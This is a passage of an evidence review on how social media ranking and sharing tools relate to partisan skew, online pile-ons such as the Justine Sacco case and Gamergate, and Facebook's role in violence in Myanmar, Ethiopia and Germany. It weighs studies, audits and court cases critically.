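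Li and Gao make clear that their rule did not catch false claims. They checked it against 805 tweets that X users had marked as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's crowd-sourced fact-checking system. Tweets with notes relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without them, so the rule would have pushed the noted tweets down slightly less. A false claim from an ordinary account may well draw many replies, including corrections.

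This study conflicts with the one on values. Li and Gao would have a platform require more replies before it spreads a post, while Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason people's feeds fill with things they object to, and Bier agreed. Since a reply can be thoughtful or furious, Li and Gao's rule might reduce links to unreliable sites but increase quarrels. Their simulation couldn't show this because it didn't measure hostility. It also compared one scoring rule with another, not with a chronological feed, so it doesn't show how much X's ranking amplified unreliable sources.

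### TikTok, where there is no obvious baseline

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared Democratic and Republican accounts, because a chronological comparison makes little sense for TikTok's main feed. Over 27 weeks before and just after the election, the researchers completed 323 week-long runs with sock puppet accounts. All the accounts posed as people aged 22 to 24 in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each had its own phone with a faked location, and the researchers wiped the phones between runs.

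Each partisan account spent its first day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the first step to provide a neutral comparison. TikTok made more than 280,000 recommendations across all the runs. Three language models classified each video from its transcript, where TikTok provided one, by voting on which party the video helped or attacked.

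Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of the second gap came from videos attacking the account's own party, which appeared at a rate of 14.2% for Democratic accounts and 5.8% for Republican ones. The rates for videos praising the other party were nearly equal, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones.

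This is good evidence that new accounts on the two sides had different experiences, but it doesn't show that TikTok favoured Republicans. If creators made more attacks on Democrats that year, or better ones, a politically neutral system would also have recommended more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by calculating what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed likes, comments, plays and follower counts. None of their 48 versions came close to explaining the gap, which rules out the simplest explanations based on popularity. But TikTok also uses private data that outsiders can't include in such a test, such as how long people watch and what they skip.

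The two groups of accounts also watched different kinds of channels on the first day. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators, so TikTok may have treated this as a preference for official clips in one group and political entertainers in the other. The accounts also responded the same way to every video, whereas a real Democrat would probably have skipped some of the attacks. Only 26% of the recommendations had English transcripts, so the partisan figures leave out most of what the accounts were shown.

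The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more from their own side. That fits the audit, though the sample was 55% Republican and people can't remember a year's videos very exactly. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *TikTok’s algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds* that an earlier audit by the same team had found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left. Recommendation systems therefore don't seem to all lean the same way politically.

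### The YouTube rabbit hole

The longest argument about recommendations was about YouTube. In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, Zeynep Tufekci wrote that after she watched Donald Trump's rallies on the site, it recommended videos by white supremacists. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. Tufekci suspected that the system recommended videos that each went a little further than the last because this kept people watching longer, a pattern critics called a rabbit hole.

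*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Raphael Ottoni and colleagues, seemed to support Tufekci. The researchers followed people who commented on political videos and found that many moved over the years from milder channels to white nationalist ones. But the comments didn't show why they moved. When the researchers followed YouTube's recommendations, they could reach the most extreme videos through suggested channels but not through suggested videos. They collected these recommendations without any viewing history, so they couldn't see what YouTube would have shown someone who was already watching extreme videos.

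Researchers who used real browsing records reached a different conclusion. Homa Hosseinmardi, Amir Ghasemian and colleagues studied more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 for *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021). Far-right videos were a small part of what people watched. People who watched them often arrived from other websites and read similar material elsewhere online. In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys of 1,181 people with their browsing records. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments. Many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone who didn't subscribe.

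These studies are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely turned ordinary viewers into extremists, but they don't rule out harm. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, after YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, so their result can't show what the system did when Tufekci wrote. Recommending extremist videos to people who already subscribe to extremist channels may also do harm by keeping them interested. And on a site with two billion users, even an effect limited to one viewer in a thousand would reach two million people.

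Even an audit that proved YouTube was pushing extreme videos wouldn't show that they changed anyone's mind. The people in Milli and colleagues' study felt worse about their opponents just after reading a tweet, but the researchers didn't check later whether the feeling had lasted. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports experiments that tested directly for changes of opinion. Researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and gave participants either balanced or heavily slanted recommendations on gun policy or the minimum wage. The slant had little effect on their opinions about either subject. But they used the site only briefly, whereas Tufekci had been worried about people who keep watching for months.

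## Studies of online outrage and mob harassment

Participants in Milli and colleagues' audit only read the angry tweets that Twitter's ranking favoured, but ordinary users can also reply to them, and sometimes thousands reply to the same person within hours. Such an attack is called a pile-on, and it usually starts after a post spreads beyond its intended audience. Two of the best-known cases, the shaming of Justine Sacco in 2013 and the Gamergate campaign of 2014, first spread widely on Twitter while its timeline was still chronological, so a ranked timeline can't have caused them.

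### How a pile-on forms

Most people write posts for readers who know them and can tell when they are joking. A pile-on often begins when someone shows such a post to the owner of a much larger account, who shares it with a scornful comment. Thousands of strangers then read the post and the comment together. Some add their own condemnation, and their followers reward them with likes. If the feed is ranked by engagement, a burst of replies can lead the system to predict more replies and show the post to people who follow nobody involved. X's former head of product has admitted that reply predictions spread ragebait in this way.

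Hardly anyone who takes part in an online attack sees all of it. In a hypothetical case, two million people see a post and one in 200 sends its author an angry message. Each sender spends ten seconds writing one sentence, but the author receives 10,000 messages, which would take nearly 28 hours to read at ten seconds each. If one in a hundred contains a threat, the author receives 100 threats.

In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin tested how bystanders see online pile-ons. They showed 3,377 people an offensive post with angry comments underneath and asked for their impressions of one commenter. People thought worse of the same commenter when many others had joined in, because they felt sorry for the offender. A platform that reviews comments one at a time will therefore miss much of what makes a pile-on seem unfair.

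People who join in online harassment often think they are doing right. For *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* (2021), the communication researcher Alice Marwick interviewed 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine who worked on user safety at platforms. In the pattern she describes, someone accuses the target of breaking a group's moral rules, an account with many followers spreads the accusation, and members of the group send abuse that they see as defending the rules. If she is right, telling users not to harass people will have little effect on those who don't see their own actions as harassment. But Marwick interviewed targets and platform staff, not attackers, so her account of the attackers' motives is second-hand.

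### Justine Sacco

On 20 December 2013 Justine Sacco, head of communications at the internet company IAC, was waiting at Heathrow for a flight to Cape Town. She tweeted to her 170 followers: "Going to Africa. Hope I don't get AIDS. Just kidding. I'm white!" Nobody replied, and she boarded the plane and fell asleep. She later told the writer Jon Ronson that she had been making fun of how sheltered Americans are.

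Ronson described what happened next in a talk broadcast by NPR (2015). One of the 170 followers sent the tweet to Sam Biddle, a journalist at the news site Gawker, who retweeted it to 15,000 people. When Sacco turned her phone on 11 hours later, she was the top trending topic on Twitter worldwide. Strangers had worked out which plane she was on and were using the hashtag #HasJustineLandedYet as they waited for her to land. One person wrote that somebody with HIV should rape her, and nobody attacked that person for it. IAC called her comment outrageous while she was still in the air and unable to explain it.

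Her account had disappeared by the early hours of 21 December, and IAC announced later that day that it had fired her, according to Adweek's *IAC's PR Chief Apparently Tweeted Bizarrely Tasteless Joke About AIDS and Africa*. She apologised publicly on 22 December. People searched for her name on Google 1.22 million times between 20 December and the end of the month, up from about 40 times a month before.

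Twitter's software contributed by picking the trending topics, which brought the story to people who followed nobody involved. But most of the steps depended on people, some of whom had their own motives. Biddle told Ronson that spreading the tweet had felt "delicious" and that he was sure Sacco was fine. He later wrote that "outrage is traffic", in an article quoted in Adweek's *Gawker's Sam Biddle Sits Down With His Twitter Prey*, and Gawker made its money from traffic. Ronson, who calls Twitter a "mutual approval machine", thinks some of the crowd were genuinely upset, while others enjoyed the approval of people who already agreed with them.

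### Gamergate

The Sacco affair was over in days, but Gamergate lasted more than a year. In August 2014 a former partner of the game designer Zoë Quinn published a blog post about their relationship. Members of the anonymous forum 4chan used the post to accuse Quinn of trading sex for favourable press coverage, though the journalist they named had never reviewed Quinn's game. They tried several hashtags on Twitter without much success until the actor Adam Baldwin shared a video about Quinn under #GamerGate.

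*Building Dark Patterns into Platforms* (Trice and Potts, 2018) describes a cycle that repeated for months. Participants made an accusation, a celebrity sympathiser spread it, news sites covered the row, and the attention led to new accusations and targets. Many participants said they wanted more ethical games journalism, but many of the main targets were women, and much of the abuse was about their sexuality and looks. Quinn, the critic Anita Sarkeesian and the developer Brianna Wu all left their homes after threats. In October 2014 Sarkeesian cancelled a talk at Utah State University because someone had threatened a mass shooting and the police would not keep guns out of the hall. The FBI investigated the threats and closed the case without an arrest.

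Unlike the crowd that attacked Sacco, Gamergate gave newcomers written instructions to retweet other supporters, along with advice on how to stay anonymous and which friendly celebrities could spread their material. It organised openly, whereas other campaigns have had hidden organisers. Its stated goal was to make the other side admit wrongdoing completely and irreversibly, with no negotiation until then. Trice and Potts argue that this left the campaign with no way to end. They also sorted 100 tweets from November 2014 and found 38 that criticised someone, 22 that kept up morale and 21 about tactics. The sample is small, and opponents used the hashtag too, so the most frequent target of criticism was Gamergate itself.

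The technologist Andy Baio collected a much larger set, 316,669 tweets posted over 72 hours in October 2014 under #GamerGate and a related tag. About 69% were retweets. Only 17,000 users across both sides wrote the other 99,000 tweets, and a quarter of these original tweets came from brand-new accounts, according to The Daily Dot. Those accounts might have belonged to new recruits, people hiding their names or people running several accounts at once.

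Twitter was slow to respond. In November 2014, it let a women's media group screen harassment reports, including some unrelated to Gamergate, for three weeks. The group assessed 811 reports and passed 161 on to Twitter, which suspended 70 accounts.

In October 2014 Biddle joked on Twitter that nerds deserved bullying, and Gamergate supporters responded by pressing companies to stop advertising on Gawker. By then he had met Sacco, who had contacted him, and he later apologised to her in print, as Digiday's *The Justine Sacco redemption tour* recounts.

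### The retweet button

Chris Wetherell, who led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009, noticed Gamergate early because its slogan about ethics kept turning up in a search he had saved. He had hoped the button would help people from underrepresented groups be heard, and at first he was pleased by how well it spread news of earthquakes. In an interview for BuzzFeed News' *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*, he recalled thinking, as he watched the first Twitter mob use the button, that the team might have "handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon".

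Before 2009, users who wanted to share someone else's tweet had to copy the text, paste it into a new tweet and add the author's name. Wetherell thinks this made them look at least briefly at what they were sharing. While Twitter was developing the retweet button, he said, colleagues asked only two or three times what people would share. Gamergate's supporters could spread a false portrayal of someone faster than that person could respond, and Twitter had built no defence against this.

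Jason Goldman, Twitter's head of product when Wetherell built the retweet button, blames the quote retweet more than the button because it lets users put a mocking comment above someone else's post. He calls it "the dunk mechanism". Twitter introduced it in April 2015, so it could not have contributed to the shaming of Sacco or to Gamergate's first months.

Wetherell and Goldman are well placed to describe what Twitter considered when it built these tools, but they can't establish how much smaller the mobs would have been without them. Baio's 69% figure doesn't establish this either, and it would be much more informative alongside the share of retweets in ordinary conversations that week. Wetherell himself doesn't want to abolish the retweet button, because he thinks people would then pay the owners of large accounts to spread their messages, which would give those owners too much power.

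### Outrage and its rewards

Posts that condemn people tend to spread. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017), William Brady, Julian Wills and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They distinguished words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", from words that are only moral, such as "duty", or only emotional, such as "fear". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, mostly from people on the author's own political side.

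Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested that result on other sets of tweets in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021). They found that counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than counting the letters X, Y and Z. With data this large and noisy, almost anything can correlate with sharing. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with *Estimating the Effect Size of Moral Contagion in Online Networks* (2021), which pooled 27 studies covering 4.8 million posts and estimated that each moral-emotional word increased sharing by about 13% on average. So there is probably an effect, but it is smaller than the first study reported and varies with the subject.

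Mentioning the other side seems to matter more. *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (2021), by Steve Rathje, Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden, examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each extra word about the opposing party or its politicians raised the odds of a share by about 67%, a much stronger relationship than for moral-emotional words. On Facebook, posts that mentioned the other side also drew more "angry" reactions. The pattern has lasted. In an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, reported by Petrova (2026) in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, attacks on the other party drew vastly more engagement than posts about legislative achievements.

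None of these counts can show how much of a post's sharing came from readers' tastes and how much from ranking. Both sites were already ranking their feeds when Rathje and colleagues collected much of their data, and a post that more people see will get more shares even if readers like it no better than other posts.

Brady, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of approval in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021). They trained software to recognise outrage and analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users whose outrage earned more likes and retweets than usual expressed slightly more of it afterwards. Infuriating news on both days could have caused this, so the researchers also ran experiments in which 240 people chose what to post on a mock social media site. When outraged posts received more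 likes, participants learned to choose them more often. The mock site did not rank posts, so people can learn to express outrage from likes alone, at least in a short session with low stakes.

### A hostile minority and an exaggerated impression

Wetherell came to fear that Gamergate showed how people in general behave. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), by Justin Cheng, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, offers some support for this. The researchers gave 667 people an easy or a frustrating quiz and then asked them to join an online discussion. About 35% of comments were abusive or disruptive when the quiz was easy and the earlier comments were civil, compared with 68% when the quiz was frustrating and the earlier comments were hostile.

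A few people and communities usually produce most of the hostility online. Srijan Kumar, William Hamilton and colleagues found in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018) that fewer than 1% of communities on Reddit started 74% of the conflicts between communities there. For *Americans Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content* (2025), Angela Lee, Eric Neumann and colleagues asked 1,090 Americans what share of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was 43%, and the true figure was about 3%. Many of the messages in a pile-on would not count as severely toxic, but an error that large means people believe abusive users are common when most of the abuse they read comes from the same few.

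People also overestimate the anger behind individual posts. For *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs About Intergroup Hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they felt. Readers of the tweets thought the users were angrier than the users reported. Some users may have played down their anger, but the readers who relied most on social media for political news made the biggest errors.

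Van Bavel draws this work together in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026). He argues that platforms give a distorted reflection of society because they amplify a small set of extreme voices, which readers take for public opinion. He is answering a Facebook vice president who defended the company in 2020 by saying that its site held a mirror up to society. Van Bavel has studied the subject for years, but he co-wrote several of the studies above, so his argument is not independent of them.

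The 2024 experiment on Bluesky is the best test so far of whether ranking adds to the distortion. In *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) compared engagement-based and reverse-chronological feeds with a "diversified extremity" feed meant to limit the influence of extreme users. Each week, the 1,475 people who completed the experiment estimated how their own party felt about the other on a scale from 0 to 100, and how acceptable other Bluesky users found toxic political posts. They also rated how acceptable they found such posts themselves, so the researchers could compare the guesses with what people actually thought.

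About 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). The engagement-based feed contained more toxic political posts than the chronological one. It also contained roughly 37% more moral outrage before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with people who used the chronological feed, those who used the engagement-based feed thought their own side disliked the other side more, especially after the election.

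The second result, according to Kellogg Insight, was that people on the engagement-based feed thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people who saw more toxic posts to think that others approved of them. It suggests that a feed can make people think everyone is hostile without convincing them that hostility is acceptable. Brady suggests that people had seen other users attack those who wrote toxic posts, and concluded that the network disapproved. Northwestern University quotes him as saying the reverse, but that would have been the result he expected.

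Participants' posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. This seems at odds with the mock-site experiments, but those varied how many likes people received, whereas this experiment varied what they read. The instructions also required everyone to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, which may have hidden some differences. Bluesky users also lean left, so the results may not carry over to a site where supporters of the two parties interact more often.

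The diversified feed reduced toxic posts and outrage compared with the engagement-based one, and after the election people enjoyed Bluesky more with it. Kellogg Insight attributes this to showing fewer posts from the most prolific accounts, without judging what they wrote. But Northwestern University describes a feed that also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so some of the improvement may have come from screening content directly. Prolific accounts posted more toxic material than other people, but in the two algorithmic feeds they also scored higher on average for constructive discussion, and the diversified feed made both less visible.

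### When the crowd has a point

In his book *So You've Been Publicly Shamed*, quoted in MPR News' *Writer Jon Ronson on how shame rules the Internet* (2015), Ronson recalls his early enthusiasm for shaming, which he thought of as "the democratization of justice". One of his early examples was the British gym chain LA Fitness, which refused to let a couple cancel a membership they could no longer afford, then gave way after an outcry on Twitter. Harvey Weinstein, whose exposure set off #MeToo, had paid off accusers for decades. Public outcry may be the only recourse left to people whose complaints a company or a court has dismissed.

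In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans said that calling people out on social media for offensive posts was more likely to hold people accountable, while 38% said it was more likely to punish people who didn't deserve it. By 2022, the figures were 51% and 45%.

Some critics also think writers have given Sacco too much sympathy. The New Inquiry's *On Landings, Soft and Otherwise, and Aggressive Lacks of Proportion* points out that she lost a good job and, after a while without one, found another. Her case does show that a pile-on doesn't always end a career. But this account leaves out the rape threat, and her finding another job doesn't make the punishment any more proportionate to the offence.

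The defence works best when the target is powerful and the facts are clear, but crowds don't reliably choose such targets. In an interview with PBS News Hour, Ronson described a woman who heard a man whisper a sexist joke at a technology conference and tweeted his photograph to hold him to account. His employer fired him the next day. Other people then took revenge on her with two years of rape and death threats, which was far worse than what he suffered.

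### Ranking, sharing tools and human motives

Mobs formed online before there were retweets or ranked feeds. In 2005 a woman on the Seoul subway refused to clean up after her dog. A passenger's photographs of her spread through South Korean forums and blogs, and strangers identified her. In *Persistent Interaction Patterns Across Social Media Platforms and Over Time* (2024), Michele Avalle, Niccolò Di Marco and colleagues analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The comments went back more than 30 years to Usenet, a network of discussion groups without likes or engagement-based ranking. Longer conversations tended to be more toxic on nearly all the platforms, and toxicity had not steadily increased over the years.

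*The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (2022), by Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, draws on surveys of more than 8,000 Americans and Danes about political arguments. People who were hostile online were mostly hostile in person as well. Bor and Petersen conclude that the internet mainly makes such people more visible to strangers. This fits the evidence about a hostile minority, but platforms still bear much responsibility because their sharing tools and ranking provide that visibility.

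The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Experiments have shown that approval, a bad mood and other people's hostility can make someone post more aggressively without any ranking. The evidence on how sharing tools contribute to pile-ons is little more than the timing of the early cases, Baio's count and the memories of people who built the tools. The Bluesky experiment provides good evidence that ranking shows people more outrage. One possible reason is that posts from outside a user's own network were consistently more toxic. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from inside it. A system that looks for popular posts everywhere will show more of these outside posts than a feed limited to followed accounts.

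But Brady and colleagues measured the average feed. Pile-ons are rare and each targets one person, so the 1,475 participants may not have included a single target. Researchers would need records of harassment across a whole platform under different rankings to measure how many more people become targets because of ranking, or how much larger it makes the crowds that attack them. Only the companies have those records.

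## Social media and mass violence

Pile-ons target one person, but in Myanmar and Ethiopia people used Facebook to verbally attack whole ethnic groups while soldiers and armed civilians were killing members of those groups. Investigators agree that hatred spread on Facebook. They have found it much harder to determine how much Facebook added to the violence, or whether its ranking of posts made a difference.

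In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. Soldiers burned villages, raped women and shot people as they fled. Within a year nearly 725,000 Rohingya had escaped to Bangladesh, and UN investigators considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

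### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

In 2009 fewer than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or an internet connection at home. The country began to open up in 2011, new phone companies arrived, and by January 2018 it had about 20 million internet users and about as many Facebook users. These figures come from *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR. Most phones came with Facebook already installed. Shopkeepers often set up the accounts, and some customers never learned their own passwords. Government departments without a website had a Facebook page.

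Several of the early promises came true in Myanmar. People BSR interviewed said Facebook had greatly expanded free speech, and activists used it to organise peaceful protests. But during decades of censorship people had relied on rumour for news, and many new users had little practice in telling real news from false.

Those who posted against the Rohingya included some of the most powerful people in Myanmar. Buddhist nationalist groups, chiefly MaBaTha, had campaigned for years to "protect race and religion" from Muslims. Officials made a similar case in milder words, insisting that no such people as the Rohingya existed. In September 2017, during the operations, the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook: "Race cannot be swallowed by the ground but only by another race." The army also ran pages that hid their connection to it. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*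 (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that prepares evidence for courts, identified more than 10,000 hateful posts on 43 pages from the second half of 2017. Teachers, celebrities and religious leaders also posted against the Rohingya under their own names.

### Warnings and a shortage of Burmese speakers

Facebook had years of notice about hate speech in Myanmar. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reports in *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018) that Aela Callan, a documentary maker, raised the problem with a Facebook vice president in November 2013. In July 2014, a false rumour on Facebook that a Muslim tea-shop owner had raped a Buddhist employee led to riots in Mandalay in which two men died. In May 2015, David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the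 role in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide.

Facebook had almost nobody who could read what its users in Myanmar were writing. In early 2015, according to Stecklow, two people were reviewing posts in Burmese. Software could not make up for the shortage of reviewers. Facebook's translation tool turned a post calling for the killing of every Muslim in the country into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Many phones there used a font called Zawgyi, which encodes Burmese letters differently from the international standard, so a program built for one could misread the other. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) lists incompatible fonts and users' poor knowledge of Facebook's rules among the obstacles that UN investigators identified.

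In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger in Myanmar warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, while others warned Muslims about Buddhists. Mark Zuckerberg later told an interviewer that Facebook's systems had detected the messages. Six local organisations replied in an open letter that they had reported the messages themselves, after the messages had spread widely, and Zuckerberg apologised. A year later, local groups were still doing much of this reporting, and one person told BSR that Facebook seemed to have "outsourced the job to us".

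By autumn 2018 Facebook had more than 60 staff working on Myanmar, roughly one for every 330,000 users, and planned to have 100 by the end of the year. It reported that its software, rather than users' complaints, had found 52% of the hate speech it removed there in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% at the end of 2017. In the third quarter it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content (Facebook, 2018). Facebook had started looking for hate speech itself, but nobody knew the total, so the amount it missed can't be calculated from these figures.

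In August 2018 Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing and 19 other people and organisations. *How Facebook contributes to Myanmar violence* (Wibisono and Manurung, 2018) reports that the company removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, which almost 12 million people followed. By then most of the Rohingya refugees had been in Bangladesh for nearly a year.

### Hosting, moderation and ranking

The claim that Facebook contributed to the violence can mean that it hosted hateful posts, that it failed to remove them, or that its ranking and recommendations showed them to more people. The evidence for each is different.

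Facebook indisputably hosted posts that spread hate in Myanmar, but how far those posts contributed to violence is less certain. In March 2018 the head of the UN fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining" role, a remark reported in TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. The mission was more careful in its report to the UN Human Rights Council that August. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", but said the extent to which posts had led to actual violence still needed independent examination. BSR also wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

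The mission found Facebook's moderation response "slow and ineffective". Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) records that Facebook admitted the same day that it had been too slow. BSR's interviewees mostly thought the company's rules were adequate and its enforcement poor. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Alex Warofka, a Facebook product policy manager, accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough". Opinio Juris called BSR's assessment "anodyne", and Facebook funded the assessment and supplied some of its information. Those ties would be a reason to discount praise, but BSR's finding of neglect is about as solid as evidence of this kind gets, because it came from the company's own consultant and the company accepted it.

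Neither the UN mission nor BSR measured the effect of ranking. The mission complained that Facebook could not supply data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, and BSR recommended that the company study how such posts spread.

Four years later, Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's ranking algorithms had "proactively amplified" content inciting hatred of the Rohingya, and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered. It also concluded that Meta knew, or should have known, what its systems were doing. Under the UN's principles for business, a company that contributes to an abuse should help put it right, so Amnesty argued that Meta owed the Rohingya compensation.

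Much of Amnesty's evidence comes from internal documents about Facebook in general. In 2016 a company researcher studying extremist groups in Germany found that 64% of the people who joined them had done so through Facebook's recommendation tools. In 2019 staff wrote that "core product mechanics, such as virality, recommendations, and optimizing for engagement" were a significant reason why hate speech and misinformation flourished. If so, the same was probably true in Myanmar, where hardly anyone was removing the posts. The strongest evidence about Myanmar is a document on a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook playing or suggesting it after a different video. This is direct evidence that Facebook's recommendations spread the video, but it covers only one video and dates from 2020.

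Facebook adopted its "meaningful social interactions" formula in January 2018, so the formula can't have contributed to the massacres of 2017. The feed already favoured posts likely to draw reactions, but nobody outside the company has been able to compare what people in Rakhine saw that summer with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Some of the worst material didn't depend on the feed, because the chain messages passed from person to person in Messenger. BSR also found that most people in Myanmar spread a post by copying and pasting its text instead of pressing "share". A pasted post carries over none of the reactions to the original and makes the original harder to trace and remove.

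Hate speech against minorities is still on Facebook in Myanmar. *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) describes a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. The organisation found 612 posts serious enough to call for action and assessed 232 from Facebook in detail.

### Ethiopia and the case in Nairobi

Facebook had a similar shortage of reviewers in other countries. In *In India, Facebook Grapples With an Amplified Version of Its Problems* (2021), Sheera Frenkel and Davey Alba cite an internal document in which Facebook allocated 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States, which had about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure was incomplete because it excluded third-party fact-checkers.

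Ethiopia's war between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) began in November 2020. In autumn 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the TPLF. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes commenters who called him a snake, and others who complained that the posts would only warn him and urged people to hurry. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

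His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty adviser falsely described in posts as a TPLF agent. They accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred as well as failing to remove it. They want it to demote viral hate, hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages, and pay into a fund for victims. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) puts the fund at 1.6 billion, while allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* puts the lawsuit at $2.4 billion.

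Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there. The High Court rejected this in April 2025, because a contractor's review centre in Nairobi was handling Facebook's posts for the region when the case began. The contractor stopped this work three months after the case began. The judge also found that the case raised new questions about corporate accountability and should go before several judges, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). Amnesty International reported that Meta asked for permission to appeal. In November 2026, after the truce in Tigray had collapsed, the two sides were due back in court to argue over whether the plaintiffs could add new evidence.

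No court has yet decided whether ranking contributed to the killing of Meareg Amare. According to internal records, by spring 2020 Facebook had already weakened, in Ethiopia, the part of its formula that promoted posts likely to prompt further comments and shares. That suggests its staff thought the formula was dangerous there, but also that one of its more harmful features was less active during the war. Gathimba, citing an internal document from April 2020, writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to deleting posts because deletions could lower its engagement measure. If so, the company was also limiting moderation to protect the measure it used to rank posts.

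### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Reconstructing a murder can't show how many people would have died without Facebook. Two groups of economists have tried to estimate the effect of Facebook or a similar site on violence by comparing places with heavier and lighter use.

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied Germany after more than a million asylum seekers arrived in 2015 and 2016. They had records of 3,335 attacks on refugees over two years, from arson to assault. They measured online hostility by counting weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and local exposure by counting the page's followers in each town. They also counted followers of the page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, to account for general Facebook use.

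Towns with many AfD followers might be more violent anyway, and a terrorist attack could produce both angry posts and real attacks in the same week. The researchers allowed for both:

attacks in a town in one week = the town's usual level + the national level that week + b × (followers per head × posts about refugees that week)

Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018) found that in the weeks when the Facebook page it studied was full of posts about refugees, attacks rose more in towns with many followers of the page than in similar towns with few. The local differences it considered included wealth, newspaper sales, the number of refugees and past hate crime.

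Another possible explanation is that AfD followers simply react more strongly to bad news about refugees, wherever they hear it. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook broke down or a town lost its internet connection. They found that the extra attacks disappeared, even though the followers were still there and could still watch television. Posts about refugees were also less strongly linked to attacks when other big news competed for attention, and posts about other subjects had no such link.

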